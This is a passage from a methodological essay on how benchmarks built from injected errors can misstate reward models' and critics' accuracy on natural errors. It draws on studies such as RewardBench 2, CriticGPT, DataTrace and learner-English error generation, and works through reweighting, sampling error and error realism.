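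Some rankings hold for any mix of error types. Claude Opus 4.5 is more accurate than GPT-5.2 on all five types, by 4 to 34 points. Its lead under any mix is a weighted average of those five differences, so it can't fall below 4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 also beats the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 on every type. If each of two models is better on at least one type, some mix will reverse their order, such as a benchmark made up entirely of the type on which the trailing model is better. The mix needed to reverse the order may be unrealistic. Selene beats Claude Opus 4.5 only on Python, which would have to make up about 46% of the errors before Selene took the lead.

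Anyone choosing between two reward models can therefore start by comparing their accuracy on each error type. If one model is more accurate on every type, the benchmark's mix doesn't affect the choice. The mix can still matter if natural errors of some type are harder or easier than injected ones by different amounts for the two models.

### Error types the benchmark lacks

Reweighting works only for types that the benchmark includes. A type with no pairs has no measured accuracy, so no choice of weights can bring it in. Suppose that types absent from the benchmark make up a share m of the errors in use. Then

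accuracy in use = (1 − m) × (accuracy on the types covered) + m × (accuracy on the missing types),

and the last accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even with perfect knowledge of everything else, the estimate has a range m wide.

FormalRewardBench's filters may exclude about 14% of Lean failures. If m is 14%, the other 86% are spread evenly over the four Lean types, and GPT-5.2 does as well on natural errors as on injected ones, its accuracy in use would be between 31.8% and 45.8%. The bound from the previous section still holds if the range of a includes the missing types, but since nobody has measured those, the only safe range is the full 100 points.

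Error types missing from a test could in principle overturn a ranking that holds under any reweighting of the included types, but only if the lower-ranked model does far better on the missing ones. On the four Lean types, Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 by 15 points on average. With 14% of errors falling outside those types, GPT-5.2 would have to be more than 92 points better on the missing ones to draw level.

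*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) treats the same problem for prediction models in general. In one example, a model that predicts whether people have jobs is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. A model's accuracy on a given kind of case can be compared between two places only if both have such cases, so the paper splits a drop in accuracy into three parts: more of the hard cases that were already common, a change in accuracy on the same kind of case, and poor accuracy on cases that were rare or absent before.

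If a benchmark has the right error types in the wrong proportions, the tester can simply reweight it. If its errors of some type don't resemble natural ones, it needs new errors of that type. If a type is missing, someone has to notice that first, usually by reading real failures, so the builder's list of types deserves as much scrutiny as the individual pairs. Ulusan and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their list, but nobody has estimated what share of failures falls into them.

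### Sampling error

So far the accuracies by type have counted as known. With 50 pairs each they are rough estimates. If a reward model wins a share p of N independent pairs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in p, is

√(p (1 − p) / N),

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. At p = 0.5 and N = 50, that is 1.96 × 0.071, or about 14 points.

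The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where some of the most striking FormalRewardBench results lie. CompassJudger won 50 of 50 Python pairs, which makes 1 − p zero and gives an interval with no width, wrongly implying certainty that it never fails. It won one of 50 long-proof pairs, and there the interval runs from −2% to 6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) document both failures on small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations, even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100%. The Wilson interval is about 93 to 100% for 50 wins out of 50 and about 0.4 to 10.5% for one win. The Python and long-proof intervals don't overlap under either formula, so the difference in CompassJudger's results is real.

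Smaller differences are less certain. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.2 on forced mistakes by 4 points, or 25 wins to 23. When two models judge the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree help show which is better. In the case most favourable to Claude, it won the same 23 pairs as GPT-5.2 and two more. If the models were equally good, one of them would win both of those pairs half the time, so this is hardly evidence of a difference. Claude wins on all five error types in the measured scores, but its lead on forced mistakes might not hold on a new set of pairs.

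Selene's reversal needs the same caution. If the two models' results are treated as independent, Selene's 7.2-point lead with Python included has a margin of error of about 8 points, and GPT-5.2's 5.5-point lead without Python has a margin of about 9, so neither lead is reliable. The 58-point difference between the models on Python is well outside its margin of about 15, and it is why removing Python shifts the comparison by 12.7 points.

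Reweighting also makes the estimate noisier. With equal shares, Claude Opus 4.5's overall accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points. If 70% of errors in actual use were forced mistakes and the other three Lean types made up 10% each, the margin would grow to about 10 points, because most of the estimate would depend on 50 pairs.

Pairs that share a problem add less information than separate ones. RewardBench has 164 programming problems, each in six languages, which makes 984 pairs. If a reward model got the same result in all six versions of every problem, its margin of error near 50% accuracy would be almost 8 points, the same as for 164 independent pairs. If all 984 pairs were independent, it would be 3 points. The actual margin is presumably somewhere in between. Bowyer and colleagues recommend methods that take such clusters into account.

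Adding pairs reduces sampling error but doesn't change the mix term or the within-type term. A benchmark with 5,000 pairs, a fifth of them in Python, would measure the same quantity very precisely.

### The case for testing ability instead of frequency

A good reply to most of this is that a test with injected errors may be meant to show whether a reward model can detect a given error, not how often that error will come up. Similarly, an eye chart measures how small a letter a patient can read, not the percentage of street signs they can read. On this view, how often each error occurs in practice is irrelevant, and testing rare errors as often as common ones may even be an advantage.

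Spelling-correction researchers had this argument more than a decade ago. They studied errors in which one real word replaces another, such as "honey" for "money", and usually tested on artificial errors made by swapping a word in correct text for one with similar spelling. Zesch (2012), in *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, objected that people would rarely make many of these errors and that many were too easy. In a sample of 1,000 artificial errors, 387 swapped singular and plural, and another 57 swapped words directly related in some other way.

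He collected 466 natural errors that Wikipedia editors had later corrected, and tested two kinds of detector on both these and artificial errors. One relied on how often words occur together in a huge collection of web text, and the other on whether a word's meaning fits the words around it. He scored them by F-measure, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The word-frequency method fell from 0.60 on artificial errors to 0.35 on natural ones, while the meaning-based method rose from 0.19 to 0.23. The word-frequency method still scored higher on natural errors, but its lead shrank from 0.41 to 0.12.

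Part of that change comes from how Zesch built his natural set. To avoid counting deliberate edits as errors, he removed every correction that only changed the form of a word, such as "car" to "cars". People do make such errors, so his natural set has too few of them, while the artificial set has too many. The two sets also come from different kinds of text.

Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014), in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, answered the criticism by arguing that whether an error is easy depends on the models available at the time, so finding that some errors are easy is useful information about those models. Test builders can then revise how they generate errors to include types that current models miss, which should lead to better models. Artificial errors can also be produced in unlimited numbers and in any kind of text. Wilcox-O'Hearn treats the choice of errors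 as a research question in its own right.

The argument holds for findings about single error types. No model that Ulusan and colleagues tested wins half of the minimal-change pairs, which shows a limit on what these models can detect, no matter how rarely provers swap two hypotheses. The argument also applies to the comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to the extent that sampling error allows. It is weaker for the forced mistakes, where a loss may reflect a preference for one author's style.

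The defence that a test measures abilities does not cover overall accuracy, because an overall figure depends on how the error types are weighted, and even equal weights reflect a judgement about their importance. A builder who relies on this defence should publish the accuracy for each type and give the average little prominence, particularly if the test changes over time. If builders keep adding errors that current models miss, as Wilcox-O'Hearn suggests, the average will fall from one version to the next even though the models haven't changed. The defence also doesn't support ranking models that each do better on some types, or claiming that provers' own mistakes of a given type are as hard to catch as Claude's imitations. Ulusan and colleagues also claim realism, so they can't rely on this defence alone.

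Even a sound measurement of ability may be less informative about performance in use than it seems, because a preference pair always has exactly one wrong answer. In Wilcox-O'Hearn's results, a simple statistical model chose correctly between an original sentence and an altered copy 94.9% of the time. A detector built on the same model had to search running text. With one altered word in 200, its most aggressive setting found 77% of the errors, but only 17.6% of its alarms were correct. With one altered word in 20, the same setting still found 77%, but 69% of its alarms were correct because errors were more common.

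Best-of-N sampling has a similar problem. Suppose a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one 95% of the time, and a language model writes one correct answer and fifteen wrong ones to a hard question. If the fifteen comparisons were independent, the correct answer would score highest with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. The true figure would be higher, because a correct answer that beats one wrong answer is more likely to beat the next. It would still be well below 95% unless the same few correct answers accounted for nearly all the losses.

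## The same task tested with natural and with injected errors

The gap between a benchmark score and accuracy in use depends partly on how well reward models catch natural errors, which people who build tests with injected errors usually haven't measured. The direct way to find out is to test the same reward models on the same task and change only where the wrong answers come from. Few researchers have tried this, and the two clearest attempts, one in RewardBench 2 and one by OpenAI, suggest opposite conclusions.

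### Factual questions in RewardBench 2

Each factuality item in RewardBench 2 has one correct answer and three wrong ones. A reward model passes an item if it scores the correct answer highest, so chance accuracy is 25%. Malik and colleagues gave questions from real chatbot users to nine language models, both with and without an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers kept an item only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on which answer was best.

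Malik and colleagues then compared versions of the test whose rejected answers were all natural, all prompted, or a mix of both. Reward models scored lowest on the all-natural version. The researchers take this as a sign that reward models are good at noticing errors that a model was prompted to make.

They publish no accuracy for any of the three versions, so we know that the natural version is harder but not by how much. The released set mixes 213 natural with 269 prompted cases because natural errors alone gave too few items. (These add up to 482, but the benchmark's overview lists 475 items.) If 56% of the cases are prompted, a reward model that scores 10 points lower on the natural cases than on the prompted ones will have a published factuality score about 5.6 points above its accuracy on natural errors.

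Malik and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.85 between scores on different versions, and conclude that the choice of version wouldn't unfairly favour particular reward models. It isn't clear which versions they mean. The figure may cover only the comparison they describe just before it, between drawing an item's four answers at random from the pool and taking all four from the same model.

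Even if the correlation of 0.85 does cover natural against prompted errors, it doesn't show whether reward models score lower on one kind than on the other. If every reward model scored exactly 20 points lower on natural errors than on prompted ones, the correlation would be 1. Predicting a reward model's score on one version from its score on the other would also typically miss by √(1 − 0.85²), or about 0.53, of the standard deviation of scores. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the typical miss is about 5 points, which is small enough to tell strong reward models from weak ones but too large to separate two that are 3 points apart.

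The most likely reason for the difference is that errors made on request are easier to notice. In one printed example, which asks how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, a rejected answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Malik and colleagues don't state which of the printed answers came from a model told to insert errors, but it seems very unlikely that a model asked for an accurate answer would invent that bonus.

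Labelling mistakes could also make the natural version look harder than it is. When a model is told to make errors, that instruction supports the two judges' finding of an error. For a natural answer, the label depends on the judges alone, and they may share a misconception. If they wrongly reject a correct answer, a reward model that scores it highly is marked wrong. Malik and colleagues checked some examples by hand, but they don't report how many labels were wrong in each version.

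The experiment also doesn't sort the errors by type, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the mix term and how much from the within-type term.

### Why comparing whole subsets doesn't help

RewardBench 2 publishes accuracies for whole subsets, and some of them differ widely. In the Focus subset, all the rejected answers have injected errors, because each one replies to a reworded prompt and so does a different task. For example, when the original prompt asks about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one rejected answer describes the bombings' long-term effects on the environment. In the Math subset, the rejected answers have natural errors. The leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 98.4% on Focus and 77.6% on Math.

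The 21-point difference may not come from the source of the errors, because noticing that an answer is off topic and noticing a slip in a calculation are different skills, and a reward model can have one without the other. The table includes the leading model, a general-purpose model acting as a judge, and three reward models that Malik and colleagues trained. Tulu and Skywork are two collections of preference pairs that they used for training.

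| Reward model | Focus (injected) | Math (natural) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 77.6 | +20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 80.5 | 89.8 | −9.3 |
| Tulu 8B, trained on Tulu pairs | 71.3 | 62.3 | +9.0 |
| Tulu 8B, trained on Skywork pairs | 93.7 | 60.7 | +33.0 |
| Tulu 70B, trained on Tulu pairs | 63.2 | 65.6 | −2.4 |

The difference is negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the largest Tulu model, which would not happen if injected errors were simply easier. Changing the training pairs for the 8B Tulu model moved its Focus score by 22 points and its Math score by less than 2, though the errors in both subsets stayed the same. The difference therefore mostly reflects what a reward model has learned. To support a claim about the source of errors, Malik and colleagues would also have needed a Math subset with injected errors, or a Focus subset with answers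 that drifted off topic unprompted.

### Bugs that people inserted and bugs that people found

OpenAI ran the other comparison, on code, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to read a question and an answer and write a critique, a list of comments that each quote a passage and describe a problem in it. A critic returns text instead of a score, but like a reward model it has to detect what is wrong with an answer. Contractors compared several critiques of the same answer without knowing who or what had written them. They rated, among other things, whether each critique mentioned a particular known bug and whether it was comprehensive, meaning that it left out no clear and severe problem.

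Both test sets came from OpenAI's stream of training data, mostly Python code that ChatGPT had written for users' requests. For the first set, called edited errors, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The second set, called natural errors, consists of answers that raters had given a low score in their ordinary work, pointing out a clear problem.

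The contractors who inserted bugs could run a critic on the altered code, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each attempt, the bug meets this condition with probability 1 − p³. That is 87.5% for a bug that the critic finds half the time and 27% for one that it finds 90% of the time, so the rule mainly removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time. OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. They replaced the critic twice during the work, first using ChatGPT and later an early CriticGPT.

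The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, the reverse of what one would expect from RewardBench 2. Human reviewers took about 50 minutes per answer, and their critiques were comprehensive less often on the inserted bugs. The inserted bugs were also more severe. These two results aren't independent, because a critique is comprehensive unless it misses something severe. Overlooking a trivial natural bug therefore doesn't count against a reviewer.

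Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, but they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time on the natural bugs. Testing on the inserted bugs alone would have overstated the critics' advantage over human reviewers.

The ranking of two models may have differed between inserted and natural bugs. For most of the project, McAleese and colleagues used the share of inserted bugs caught as their main measure. On that measure, the version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone clearly beat ChatGPT, but on natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The two results use different measures, so they don't show a clean reversal. McAleese and colleagues found that this version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They also point out that it was more cautious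 in general and had received less computing power in training than ChatGPT. Still, the case suggests that a model optimised for a set of injected errors can get better at catching those errors and worse at mentioning others.

The inserted bugs were still useful for training. McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, and CriticGPT found more of the natural problems and made fewer false claims. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both sets, according to automated grading by GPT-4. Raters agree more often about critiques when they know of a specific bug to look for, which probably gave the training a clearer signal. So unrepresentative errors can teach a model something that carries over to natural errors, but they are less suited to measuring how much carries over.

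### Classifiers that look for tampering

People who edit code may leave surface cues, such as odd spacing or variable names. To check for these, OpenAI trained discriminators, models that predict whether someone has tampered with a piece of code. Small discriminators struggled and performance improved smoothly with size, with no sign of a simple cue that revealed the edits. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

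The same check would take little effort to run on FormalRewardBench's forced mistakes and long proofs, to see whether Claude's style distinguishes the wrong proofs from the correct ones.

However, a discriminator of this kind compares altered code with unaltered code, so it doesn't test whether inserted bugs are realistic. A test of realism would compare inserted bugs with natural ones. If a strong classifier couldn't tell them apart, that would be good evidence that the two distributions overlap. McAleese and colleagues report no such classifier, and write that the distributions are quite different. They suggest training models to insert bugs, in the hope of getting errors closer to those models make.

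### How selection produces opposite results

RewardBench 2 instructed a model to make subtle errors but did not require them to go undetected. At OpenAI, people looked for bugs to insert that a critic would miss, so the errors were selected for being hard to find. By choosing between these methods, a test builder can make injected errors easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Natural errors are selected too, since OpenAI's natural bugs are only those that a rater noticed. As an invented example, suppose half of all bugs are easy and half are hard. Raters notice 80% of the easy bugs and 20% of the hard ones, while a critic finds 90% of the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones. The critic finds 60% of all the bugs, but 78% of those that raters noticed, because four fifths of those are easy. If OpenAI's one-in-three rule is instead applied to all the bugs using the same critic, only about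 22% of the remaining bugs are easy, and the critic finds 43%. The same critic's score on the same pool of bugs is therefore 43% or 78%, depending on how the bugs were filtered.

OpenAI's other results suggest that its raters missed many natural errors. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly from non-code tasks, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

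Another experiment used natural errors identified by automatic tests rather than by raters. OpenAI sampled many solutions to difficult programming-contest problems and used the tests to find some that passed and some that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution from a pair without running the code. Critiques from an early critic didn't help them significantly. The errors were ordinary mistakes by a model trying to solve the problems, and both people and the critic found them very hard to spot. This sampling was also selective, since the problems were hard and a correct solution might take many attempts. But the experiment shows that natural errors needn't be easier to spot than adversarially inserted ones.

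RewardBench 2 makes a fairer comparison in this respect, because the same two models filtered the natural and the prompted answers. Answers with natural errors that both models missed could not be used as rejected answers, so the remaining natural errors were probably easier than a typical sample, but they were still harder than the prompted errors.

*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for hallucinations (unsupported or false statements that models produce), separates errors into natural, semi-natural and synthetic. Semi-natural errors are a model's own, but the test builder picked or changed the conditions to produce more of them. FormalRewardBench's long proofs and the contest solutions fit in this group. *Mycelium* warns against treating such errors as an unbiased sample of what models do.

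Who wrote the error may also matter. Contractors wrote OpenAI's bugs, whereas models wrote the prompted errors in RewardBench 2. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports that language-model judges are substantially worse at grading students' real mathematical reasoning than at grading synthetic solutions. Its "real" errors are human ones, so the synthetic solutions are closer to what a reward model sees when it scores model output. If the result holds for code, bugs written by people might be hard for critics partly because they are unfamiliar, though that wouldn't explain why human reviewers also found them harder.

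### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The largest reported gap between planted and real errors comes from database queries. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested a confidence score for a system in which a language model (GPT-5.1) turns a question into a query, runs it and writes up the result. The score combines automatic checks (such as whether the tables exist), a judge model's assessment and the agreement among five sampled answers. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer from the user.

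Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in answers labelled correct. They also rescored each answer without the planted error as a control, because many correct answers were withheld based on their scores. The last column counts only the cases whose control was not withheld.

| Planted error | Withheld | Newly withheld because of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented table, bad join, placeholder code used as a value, or wrong number | 100% of each kind | 149 of 149 |
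| Wrong time window | 90% | 32 of 35 |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a sum for an average | 75% | 26 of 37 |
| Answer to a changed question | 75% | 29 of 40 |
| Partial answer | 70% | 28 of 40 |

The score withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced by itself and 35.7% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished the two. If false alarms were as common among wrong answers as among correct ones, the score reacted to the actual error in only about 12% of the natural cases. For planted errors, the figure is 264 out of 301, or 88%.

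Most of that gap probably comes from the mix of errors. Venkat and Anjali planted errors to test whether each check catches the failure it was built for, so every planted kind has a matching check. GPT-5.1 rarely invented tables on these databases. Venkat and Anjali describe the typical serious failure as a valid query that answers a slightly different question. The judge flagged 63% of planted errors of that kind as mismatches with the question. It flagged a mismatch in at most 5.5% of the real answers, and about a third of the answers it flagged were correct, so it caught at most about 14% of the natural errors this way. Either few of GPT-5.1's errors were misreadings of the question, or the planted misreadings were more obvious than the real ones.

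The comparison is imperfect because the planted errors are in answers to questions that GPT-5.1 got right, while the natural ones are in answers to questions it got wrong, which are presumably harder. A second problem is that a language model supplied the labels. When Venkat and Anjali relabelled the same answers with a rebuilt version of the labeller, measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%, so the 43.7% figure depends on how strict the labeller is. Still, labelling alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. They conclude that tests with planted errors overstate how often errors are detected in actual use, and they recommend reporting both figures.

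Tests with injected errors may still rank detectors correctly. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that turn a business problem into a mathematical optimisation model and code to solve it. They built 1,266 answers with one injected error each and collected 6,292 expert-labelled answers from 13 models, all for the same 484 problems. They compared a detector that makes a single call to a language model with OptArgus, which divides the checking among specialised agents.

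OptArgus did better than the simpler detector on both sets. On the injected errors, its first diagnosis gave the right broad category of error 76.7% of the time, against 72.3% for the simpler detector. On the natural answers, its F-measure for detecting errors was 0.617, against 0.521. The order was also the same when Li and colleagues switched the underlying language model. But two detectors have only two possible orders, so the agreement is weak evidence that injected errors rank detectors the way natural errors do. The measures are also too different to show which set was harder. A test of ranking would need many detectors and the same measure on both sets.

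Some studies that appear to compare natural and injected errors really compare two kinds of injected error. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how close an answer's meaning is to its source text. The detectors raised no false alarms on a dataset whose wrong answers came from swapping answers between questions. On HaluEval, a widely used hallucination dataset, their false-alarm rate was 100%. The paper treats the HaluEval cases as real hallucinations, but most of them came from instructing ChatGPT to hallucinate. The result shows that prompted errors can be much harder to detect than swapped answers, though the two datasets also contain different questions.

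HaluEval has surface cues of its own. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared the wording of each hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer, using a standard measure of word overlap and no language model. This separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On datasets with this flaw, detectors that exploited it scored between 0.85 and 1.00, but fell to near chance once the researchers removed the cue. HaluEval's errors are thus almost undetectable by one method but very easy to detect by another, so it is hard to call a set of errors easy or difficult without naming the detector.

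The most encouraging recent result comes from *HalluPeer* (2026), which trained detectors on scientific peer reviews with false claims inserted. It then tested them on 1,161 real reviews from the NeurIPS conference, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector caught all 20, though with so few cases the Wilson interval for its true detection rate is about 84% to 100%. It also flagged 22.1% of the other reviews, or about 250, so only about one flagged review in 14 contained a hallucination that annotators had found. Some of the 250 may contain real errors that annotators missed, since this natural set, like OpenAI's, includes only the errors people noticed.

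## How closely injected errors match the errors models make

Comparing accuracy on injected and natural errors shows which are harder to catch, but not how the errors differ. They may differ in type, wording, position in the answer or number per answer. Few researchers have measured these differences, and most of those who have work on related problems such as data pipelines, arithmetic and learners' English.

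### Different faults, same order of models

Companies often produce their reports with a data pipeline, a chain of programs in which each reads tables that earlier ones wrote, so a fault early in the chain may show only at the end. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) gives the example of a dashboard that shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table three steps back supplies the previous day's exchange rates. The benchmark gives a language-model agent a symptom like this and counts the case as solved if the agent names the faulty object. The agent returns a diagnosis instead of a score, but like a reward model it has to work out what is wrong.

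In most of the cases, a program injects a fault into a working pipeline, for example by renaming a column or duplicating records, and runs it again. To see how typical these faults are, Kwok and colleagues also collected ten real incidents from the same family of databases, keeping only those whose symptom appeared before the repair and disappeared after it.

The injected faults and the real incidents had no fault family in common, so the total variation distance between their fault families was 1.0, the maximum. Nearly all the real incidents were logic errors, in which a query ran without an error message but didn't calculate what the analyst meant. The injected faults were mostly structural damage, and some caused visible error messages. The total variation distance between the two sets' symptom types was 0.67. The number of steps between fault and symptom also differed. Kwok and colleagues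 found a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.63, which means that the share of cases with at most a given number of steps differed by up to 63 percentage points between the sets.

The true distance may be somewhat below 1.0, because ten incidents are a small sample. A family that causes 10% of all real incidents would be missing from a random sample of ten about 35% of the time.

Kwok and colleagues then ran three models on both sets. Later they repeated the test with three newer models and 40 real incidents. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model named the right object.

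| Model | Injected faults | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.4 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5 | 0.0 |

Within each group of three, the order is the same on both sets. This is consistent with the distance of 1.0, which describes the faults and doesn't constrain the models. A model that is better at nearly everything stays ahead when the mixture of faults changes, as Claude Opus 4.5 does against GPT-5.2 on FormalRewardBench. The newer models come close to this pattern. Kwok and colleagues list accuracy for six families of injected fault, counting only diagnoses for which the agent had also inspected enough of the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol beats DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five of the six, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same five. The exception is renamed columns,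 where all three score between 8% and 15%.

Kwok and colleagues report a rank correlation of 1.0 for both comparisons but warn that three models are too few for it to mean much. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated tests would agree completely one time in six. The newer models also had widely spaced scores, about 69%, 41% and 20%, so almost any test of diagnostic skill would rank them in that order. Two models with similar scores are harder to rank. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 solve 64.1% and 63.3% of the injected cases, with Kimi ahead on duplicate keys and Claude ahead on wrong join keys, but nobody tested them on the real incidents.

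Even the order of the three newer models is partly uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved two of 40 real incidents and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved none. If the two models were equally good, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes were DeepSeek's.

Percentage scores on injected faults are a poor guide to scores on real incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 29 points higher on real incidents than on injected faults, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores 36 points lower, so the gap between them grows from 27 points to 92. Some of this may come from the databases, since the injected cases in the second comparison covered a wider range of them. But no single correction could turn these models' injected scores into their real ones, because one model's score rises and the other's falls. A reward-model test that behaved like this would probably tell a strong model from a weak one, but its percentages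 could be far too high or far too low.

### Errors that match word for word

A test builder might respond by copying natural errors more closely. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) did this about as thoroughly as anyone has in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, though their aim was to train small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in four-digit multiplication and 4×4 Sudoku. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four steps with wrong ones. They followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.

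To design the multiplication errors, researchers trained models only on correct solutions, read through the models' mistakes, and settled on six types of error. One is a carrying error, such as adding 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252 instead of 96,252. The others change one or two digits or add a small random number.

They then measured how well the injected errors covered the natural ones. They collected about 100 solutions in which a model trained only on correct solutions had made a calculation error, cut each solution off just before the first wrong step, and had the injector produce 10,000 wrong versions of that step. Coverage, the share of natural errors that appeared digit for digit among the 10,000, was 95.3% for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2.

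Coverage is a lenient measure. An error that the injector produces only once in 3,000 attempts will still appear in 10,000 attempts about 96% of the time. Coverage also doesn't fall when the injector produces many errors that no model would make. Wu and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability that the injector would produce each natural error on a single attempt. This probability was above 15% for about 70% of Qwen's errors and 30% of Gemma's, which is a close match given how many wrong numbers are possible.

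The training still did little for the models' final answers. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 points, and Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. The gains were small because the models handled natural errors worse than injected ones. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the trained models unfinished solutions that ended in an error. On multiplication, Gemma noticed 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen noticed 100% and 78%, but it corrected 99% of the injected errors and only 40% of the natural ones. Even when it announced a mistake, it sometimes wrote the same wrong step again. On Sudoku, Qwen noticed 94% of injected errors and 8% of natural ones. Wu and colleagues measured coverage only for multiplication, so a poorer match between injected and natural Sudoku errors may explain part of that gap.

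The injected errors matched natural ones well, but the results differed greatly. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the context of the errors. They measured coverage at steps where a model had gone wrong, but during training the injector chose steps at random, and the model could do most of them. Natural errors occur at steps the model can't do reliably, and a model that miscalculates a sum is likely to miscalculate it again when it checks.

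Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right. It detects every wrong result at the steps it can do, but only 20% of wrong results at the steps it can't. Errors injected at random fall on the easy steps 95% of the time, so the model detects 96% of them. Its natural errors all fall on the hard steps, so it detects only 20% of those. The wrong number at any given step could be the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the errors fall.

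The same thing could happen to a reward model, which often starts as a copy of a language model similar to the one whose answers it scores, and may find the same steps hard. An error inserted into a proof that a prover completed is in a part the prover could handle. Such errors aren't necessarily easy to detect, as the results on FormalRewardBench's minimal changes show. But copying the wording of natural errors doesn't ensure that injected ones are equally hard to detect.

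The experiment is limited as evidence about reward models because the trained models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were continuing a solution, not scoring one. Wu and colleagues also counted an error as noticed only if the model announced it in the next step, although in one of their printed examples the model made a successful correction near the end. They do not establish what happens inside the model when it recognises an error.

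### Whether people can tell the difference

An older way to judge realism is to ask someone to pick out the artificial sentences. In *Wronging a Right*, Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) trained a translation model to turn correct English into the English of language learners, to produce training data for grammar checkers. They tried three ways of choosing the words of each sentence: always taking the most likely next word, sampling at random, and beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences and returns the most likely. For each method, one evaluator read 50 generated sentences mixed with 50 that learners had written in an English exam, and marked the ones that seemed clearly artificial. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

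| Method | Sentences marked | Of those, artificial | Share of all 100 judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word | 16 | 13 | 60% |
| Random sampling | 22 | 14 | 56% |
| Beam search | 14 | 7 | 50% |

In the study by Kasewa and colleagues, the beam-search sentences passed for human ones, since the evaluator did no better than chance at spotting them. Some of the most-likely-word sentences did look artificial. The evaluator marked 16 sentences in that test and was right about 13, which would happen by luck only about once in 100 tries. Kasewa and colleagues highlight the evaluator's best F-measure, 39.39 out of 100, as a sign that most of the sentences pass for human ones, but this overstates the case. The score is low mainly because the evaluator marked so few sentences, and marking all 100 as artificial would have scored 66.7.

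Yet the beam-search errors were spread across parts of speech differently from the learners' errors. Kasewa and colleagues sorted samples of errors by part of speech. Nouns accounted for 13% of the learners' errors and 43% of the beam-search errors, and verbs for 34% and 16%. Calculated from their table, the total variation distance from the learners' errors is 0.38 for beam search and about 0.35 for the other two methods. So beam search, whose sentences the evaluator couldn't spot, was, if anything, slightly further from the learners' mixture than the other methods. Different people labelled the generated errors and the learners' errors, which may account for part of the distance.

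Someone reading one sentence at a time can't see that noun errors are three times too common. If the evaluator had known the proportions, calling every noun or adjective error artificial would have been right about 69% of the time. For the same reason, Ulusan and colleagues could spot implausible errors by reading 50 FormalRewardBench pairs, but couldn't tell whether plausible ones appeared too often.

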